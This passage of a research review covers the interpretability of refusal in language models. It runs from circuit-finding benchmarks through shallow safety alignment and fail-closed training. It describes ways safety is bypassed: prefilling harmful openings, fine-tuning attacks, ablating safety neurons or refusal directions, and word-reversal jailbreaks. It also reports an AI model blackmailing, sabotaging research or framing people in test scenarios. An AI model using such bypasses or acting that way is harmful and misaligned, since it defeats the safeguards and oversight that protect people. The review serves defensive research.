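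f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

For example, if m is 4 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 2.6 for the proposed one, f is 5.6/7 = 0.8. Leaving out components that oppose the correct answer can raise f above 1.

Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot f against size so that they don't judge a method by one arbitrary cutoff. The area under the curve is larger when the circuits perform better. The area between the curve and 1 is zero when the circuits behave like the full model, and grows as f moves above or below 1. A study of refusal would also have to choose between these measures, using the first to find components that promote refusal, or the second to find both those and the components that work against it.

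The next table gives the second measure, where lower is better, for the task of completing sentences with the right name. The last column shows how well each method ranked true connections above false ones in a small model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. In that column, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
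| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Across all tasks and models, EAP-IG with averaging between inputs did best. Exact patching did much worse than attribution patching in two of the three columns here. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point out that testing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Single removals had the same weakness in the memorization tests.

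The score also depends on whether the ranking and the test use the same replacement values. A version of attribution patching that used average activations as replacements reached 0.78 on the known circuit, better than the overall winner, but its circuits were less faithful on nearly every task. Mueller and colleagues had expected methods that use altered prompts to do better, because the test uses them too.

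In a shared task based on the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged three gradient-based scores with a learned mask that started from one of them. On three combinations of model and task, the average area under the curve rose from 1.59 for the best single baseline to 1.83, while the average distance from the full model stayed at 0.03. Averaging only the three gradient scores improved neither measure, so the gain came from adding a different kind of method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that another team improved its results by discarding connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts.

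None of the baselines or described entries perturbs weights, so the benchmark results don't yet show how sensitivity maps compare. Researchers could submit a weight-based ranking of components, but it would be at a disadvantage because the benchmark counts each component as all of its outgoing connections. This is probably why component-level attribution patching scored so poorly.

### Swapping an output or deleting it

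Rankings can differ even when the prompts, the measure and the place of intervention are the same. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, changed the output of each of GPT-2 Small's 24 attention and MLP blocks at the last token of factual prompts. They either set it to zero or replaced it with the same block's output on another prompt, chosen to be similar in difficulty. If Y is the logit lead of the correct answer, the score for either change is

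S = average of (Y − Y_changed)² / (2 · variance of Y)

The first MLP ranked 1st of 24 under swapping, 9th under deletion, and 13th by AtP\*, the corrected form of attribution patching. In one example, swapping in its output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival pushed "Yahoo" from 1st place to 95th as the completion of "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". Swapping in wrong information can therefore harm a prediction more than deleting the right information. The same MLP showed the opposite pattern on the name-completion task, so the difference depends on the task as well as the component.

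Guo and colleagues then kept only the two highest-ranked blocks and deleted the other 22. The model retained 70.0% accuracy with the two blocks chosen by swapping and 57.4% with the two chosen by deletion. Scores from deleting one block at a time were therefore less useful than swapping scores, even though the test itself consisted of deletions. This is narrow evidence, since it compares only two pairs of blocks in a small model.

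### What a fair comparison for refusal needs

A comparison of refusal maps should use a single chat model whose base version is available for weight patching. Every method should rank components by the same metric, such as the refusal logit gap. Interventions make that gap unreliable, so the final test should use judged answers and count unusable output separately.

The selected sets should contain equal numbers of weights, since an MLP layer, a head and a neuron differ greatly in size. Plotting the change in refusal against the share of weights selected, as the benchmark does with connections, would keep the results from depending on one cutoff. Each set should be compared with randomly chosen weights from the same layers and types of matrix, and its effect on unrelated tasks should be checked.

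Correlations between maps need a noise ceiling. Suppose that recomputing each map on fresh prompts gives a correlation of r₁ with the original for one method and r₂ for the other. The highest correlation to expect between the two methods is then about

√(r₁ · r₂)

With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.8, this is 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.5 would indicate strong agreement. The two methods should use different prompts, because using the same prompts would also give them shared errors. Chen and colleagues computed a suitable figure by correlating circuits from two random fifths of their data. After ordinary fine-tuning in their forgetting tests, it was 0.75 to 0.78 for attention and 0.88 to 0.96 for MLPs. Such ceilings would help show how much noise contributes to the disagreement between sensitivity and ablation in the bracket study, or between weight and activation patching for instruction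 following.

The last requirement is an intervention that none of the methods used to make its ranking. No single intervention is neutral, since deletion favors ablation maps and restoring base weights favors weight patching. Researchers could instead test every ranking under every intervention and give each ranking the most credit for success on interventions its method didn't use. Qi and colleagues' comparison of six lists of safety weights came fairly close to this, but it used only noise, which favors their own score. Deleting the same weights, or resetting them to the base model's values, would show whether their list still performs best.

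## Senses in which safety training is shallow

Researchers who call safety training shallow can mean at least five things: that it affects only the first few tokens of an answer, that its effects depend on a small number of weights, that those effects are located in particular layers, that the trained model is close to its base model in weight space, or that the training hides harmful abilities without changing them. One of these can be true without another. The table gives four hypothetical ways to make a base model with 7 billion weights safer. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes.

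| Invented change | First tokens only | Few weights | One layer | Distance from base | Abilities intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight rises by 1 and favors refusal openers at the start of an answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| One weight rises by 1 and favors refusal at every token | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Every weight moves by 0.00001, and together they favor refusal openers at the start | Yes | No | No | 0.84 | Yes |
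| 100 million weights in one layer move by 0.01 and erase knowledge of explosives | No | Yes | Yes | 100 | No |

A model can be close to its base version in weight space even if training changed every weight, because many tiny changes can add up to a smaller distance than changing a single weight by 1.

A real model can also need more depth for a behavior without needing more weights. Ouro-1.4B sends each token through the same stack of layers up to four times, so its later passes have no weights of their own. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that, counting only coherent answers, the model refused 66.4% of harmful prompts and 40.0% of harmless ones after one pass, and 71.6% and 15.1% after two. The second pass made the model better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. The model also solved far fewer math problems after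 one pass (43% against 70%), so part of the difference is general weakness.

### The first few tokens

The idea of token depth comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. (They are not the team behind the ESI score.) They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each position k of those answers:

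D_k = KL(p_chat(next token | x, y_<k) ‖ p_base(next token | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request and y_<k is the harmful answer before token k. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Some of this pattern is probably unrelated to safety, since Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the differences between chat and base models shrank as ordinary text got longer. Repeating the measurement on harmless answers would show how much of the pattern is unrelated to safety.

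Their experiments with forced openings are better evidence. When they made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma, so the base models could already complete a refusal once it was started. Forcing a harmful opening had the opposite effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when it began with the first 40.

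Safety training can make harmful answers rare by changing only the probability of their first token. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the product is 0.0009 and the model looks safe. An attacker who supplies the first token raises the probability of a harmful answer to 0.9. The model also gets little training in refusing after it has started to help, because people who write example answers rarely include such cases, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which by then nearly always open with a refusal.

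Fine-tuning attacks seem to exploit the same weakness. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest for the first few tokens. They then tried penalizing changes to the model's predictions, much more strongly for the first five tokens than for later ones. With this penalty, the attack success rate after full fine-tuning on the same examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This protects a model when a company lets customers fine-tune it, but not when an attacker already has the weights.

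A compliant model also lies close to the chat model in weight space, since six small steps are enough to reach it. The compliant model isn't necessarily the base model, so the experiment doesn't measure how far safety training moved the weights.

Not every refusal depends on its opening words, since ablating the refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B mostly changed the wording rather than the decision.

### Training that reaches later tokens

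To deepen the effect, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers to 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. When the model's answer was started with 40 harmful tokens, attack success fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. For optimized suffixes on AdvBench, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness barely changed. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's safety, though in several cases less completely. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, described deep alignment as necessary but not sufficient.

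Later methods changed where in an answer the effect falls. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with direct preference optimization, the standard way to learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models. Prefilling attacks, which supply the start of an answer, were also less effective.

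*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before replying. The difference from an unaligned model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *ShallowDefend* concludes that this removes the single point of attack. But overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so an attacker who can write part of the model's output can target the decision. Training did also make the reply itself more resistant.

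A model can also start producing harmful text late in an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow alignment to a model's tendency to continue in line with what it has already written, and warns that an attacker can trigger this tendency well after the opening. Defenses that protect only the first few tokens would not stop such an attack.

The model may still represent the harm at that point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, activations at those tokens clearly separate harmful from harmless text. The separation improves as the answer gets longer, while activations at the answer's own tokens give a much weaker signal. As with the probes at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, though, the model may not use this information.

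### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues is a general form of the claim that training hides abilities without changing them. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Li and Kim (2024) proposed a narrower version in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. In their version, a model that can carry out a harmful request must already have the knowledge to do so, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and to give it a few standard refusals.

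Li and Kim looked for this choice between refusing and complying in the activations of Llama models. In models with safety training, the activations for a harmful request were closer to those for the same request followed by the start of a refusal than to those for the request followed by the start of a compliant answer. The pattern was strong in every layer, including the first. This fits the hypothesis, but they acknowledge that it isn't sufficient evidence, since safety training may have made other changes too.

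They also scored neurons and input channels by how much their activations varied on harmful and ordinary prompts, and removed those that mattered mainly for safety:

| Model and share removed | Attack success with system prompt | Without system prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat, 1.3% | 3% → 19% | 18% → 84% | 58.3% → 56.9% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, 1.4% | 2% → 80% | 29% → 93% | 61.2% → 57.6% |

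Llama 2 with its system prompt still refused most requests, so these units can't be the only source of its refusals.

Freezing the safety units and the top 6% of units shared with other abilities gave some protection during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary instructions raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.2% to 11.9%, but only to 3.7% with those units frozen. In Llama 3, where Li and Kim froze the first 12 layers, the rate reached 61.2% without their method and 51.4% with it. Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from freezing, but their fine-tuning raised attack success above 90%. Freezing may help when fine-tuning weakens safety mildly, but not when it weakens safety more severely.

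These results support part of the hypothesis. If removing 1.4% of units brings back harmful answers, the abilities behind those answers must have survived safety training. Tice and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about deliberate underperformance. But abilities that survive can still change. Li and Kim also found that many units used for ordinary tasks in the base model had taken on a safety role in the chat model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that localized refusal suggests some refusals are modular but does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

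The hypothesis also suggests fixing this by making the model choose again as it writes. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, had models reassess the request and their answer so far at the steps where this was necessary. The models resisted attacks much better, with less than 20% overhead.

### Why random noise misses the sensitive directions

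Chat models keep refusing harmful requests when small random noise is added to all their weights, but removing about 3% of the weights can end their refusals. Nguyen and colleagues cite even smaller estimates of what safety depends on, from one study that traced it to 50 attention heads in Llama models and another that bypassed it through a single neuron.

The flat basin and the small critical set seem to conflict, because noise in every weight also reaches the critical ones. What it lacks is coordination. Suppose refusal depends on 3% of 7 billion weights, or 210 million, and changing any one of them by a fraction ρ of its size moves the refusal logit gap by ρ·c, up or down. If every change pushes the gap down, the total is

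210,000,000 · ρ·c

If the signs are random, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical total is

√210,000,000 · ρ·c ≈ 14,500 · ρ·c

The coordinated change is about 14,500 times as effective as random noise, although both alter the same weights by the same amounts. If the gap starts at 10 and a coordinated change of 0.1% reduces it to zero, c is about 0.00005. Random noise of 10%, a hundred times larger, then shifts the gap by only about 0.07.

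In a model with n weights, a random step of length R typically moves R/√n along any one direction chosen in advance. If moving one unit along a sensitive direction stops a model with 7 billion weights from refusing, a random step typically has to be about 84,000 units long to move that far along it. If there are 100 such directions at right angles to each other, the step still has to be about 8,400 units long to move one unit within the space those directions span.

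Real basins end sooner than this because the effects of curvature add up, while first-order effects cancel. Deleting the critical weights is also very different from adding small noise, since it changes each of them by 100% and removes whatever they compute together.

In the ESI experiment, noise in 1% of Llama 3's weights broke many refusals. Noise of the same size in all the weights would disturb that 1% just as much, so the experiment almost certainly used more noise than the model could tolerate in all its weights.

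Shahani and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to models' activations rather than their weights, and harmful output rose by up to 27%. Deeper safety tuning gave no added protection, which suggests that more tuning doesn't automatically make refusals more robust. The result doesn't measure the width of a safety basin, because a change in activations may not correspond to any single change in the weights.

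### Training several mechanisms at once

If refusal fails because it depends on one mechanism, training could add more mechanisms. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeatedly find a direction whose removal stops refusals, delete it along with all the directions found before it, and fine-tune the model to refuse anyway. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original ones.

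After ten rounds on Llama3-8B, deleting all ten directions raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that deleted just the newest direction in each round, attack success was 97%. The variant also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but they weren't independent. Even for the full method, ten is a generous count, because only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts. The refusals that remain after all ten are deleted may come from something other than a direction.

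Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defense, which trains models against disruptive changes to their activations, lowered it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two defenses was not statistically significant.

Coalson and Hong then removed safety neurons from four of the models with Wei and colleagues' method, using Wanda scores and set difference at many cutoffs. Three of the original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% with less than an 8% drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks. The retrained models reached that rate only with a drop of about 19%. Llama3-8B was the most resistant of the original models, reaching 88% after a 13% drop, while its retrained version reached only 78% after a drop of nearly 25%.

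They interpret this as redundancy among neurons, but training may instead have made refusal use the same neurons as ordinary abilities. Removing refusal would then reduce accuracy more, even without any spare copies. Removing groups of neurons separately and together, as in the bracket study, could distinguish the two explanations. The test identified refusals by their opening words, so some of the "successful attacks" on badly damaged models may be nonsense. If so, the retrained models are sturdier than the figures suggest.

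Retraining a model to refuse without relying on any one direction did not always make it refuse once a compliant answer had begun. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of such an answer, the retrained Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers to 83.5% to 87.5% of requests. The retrained Gemma and Qwen models did so for at most 5.5%.

Training on recovery examples, the method Qi and colleagues introduced to deepen alignment, made three of four models much harder to break by deleting a refusal direction. In the fourth, Gemma2-9B, deleting the mean-difference direction still gave an attack success rate of 42.5%, compared with 60.0% before the training. A jailbreak that reverses the order of the words in a request worked 82% of the time on this model and almost eliminated its activity along the refusal direction. Restoring that activity cut the success rate to zero, while adding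 a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

### How far alignment training carries over

A behavior can be deep in any of these senses and still appear only in situations that resemble the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why* using fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's reasons lowered it to about 3%. However, training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits.

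In a dataset less similar to the test, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this dataset matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the model also did better in the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs, meant to change those expectations, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The tendencies from pretraining seem to have remained available after safety training, much as the superficial hypothesis proposes for harmful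 abilities.

What a model learns from fine-tuning can also depend on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. Copying only the weight changes from fine-tuning could therefore miss part of what produced the behavior.

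Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If refusal is similar, a map of the weights that affect refusal, made using chat prompts, may not apply when the same model works as an agent.
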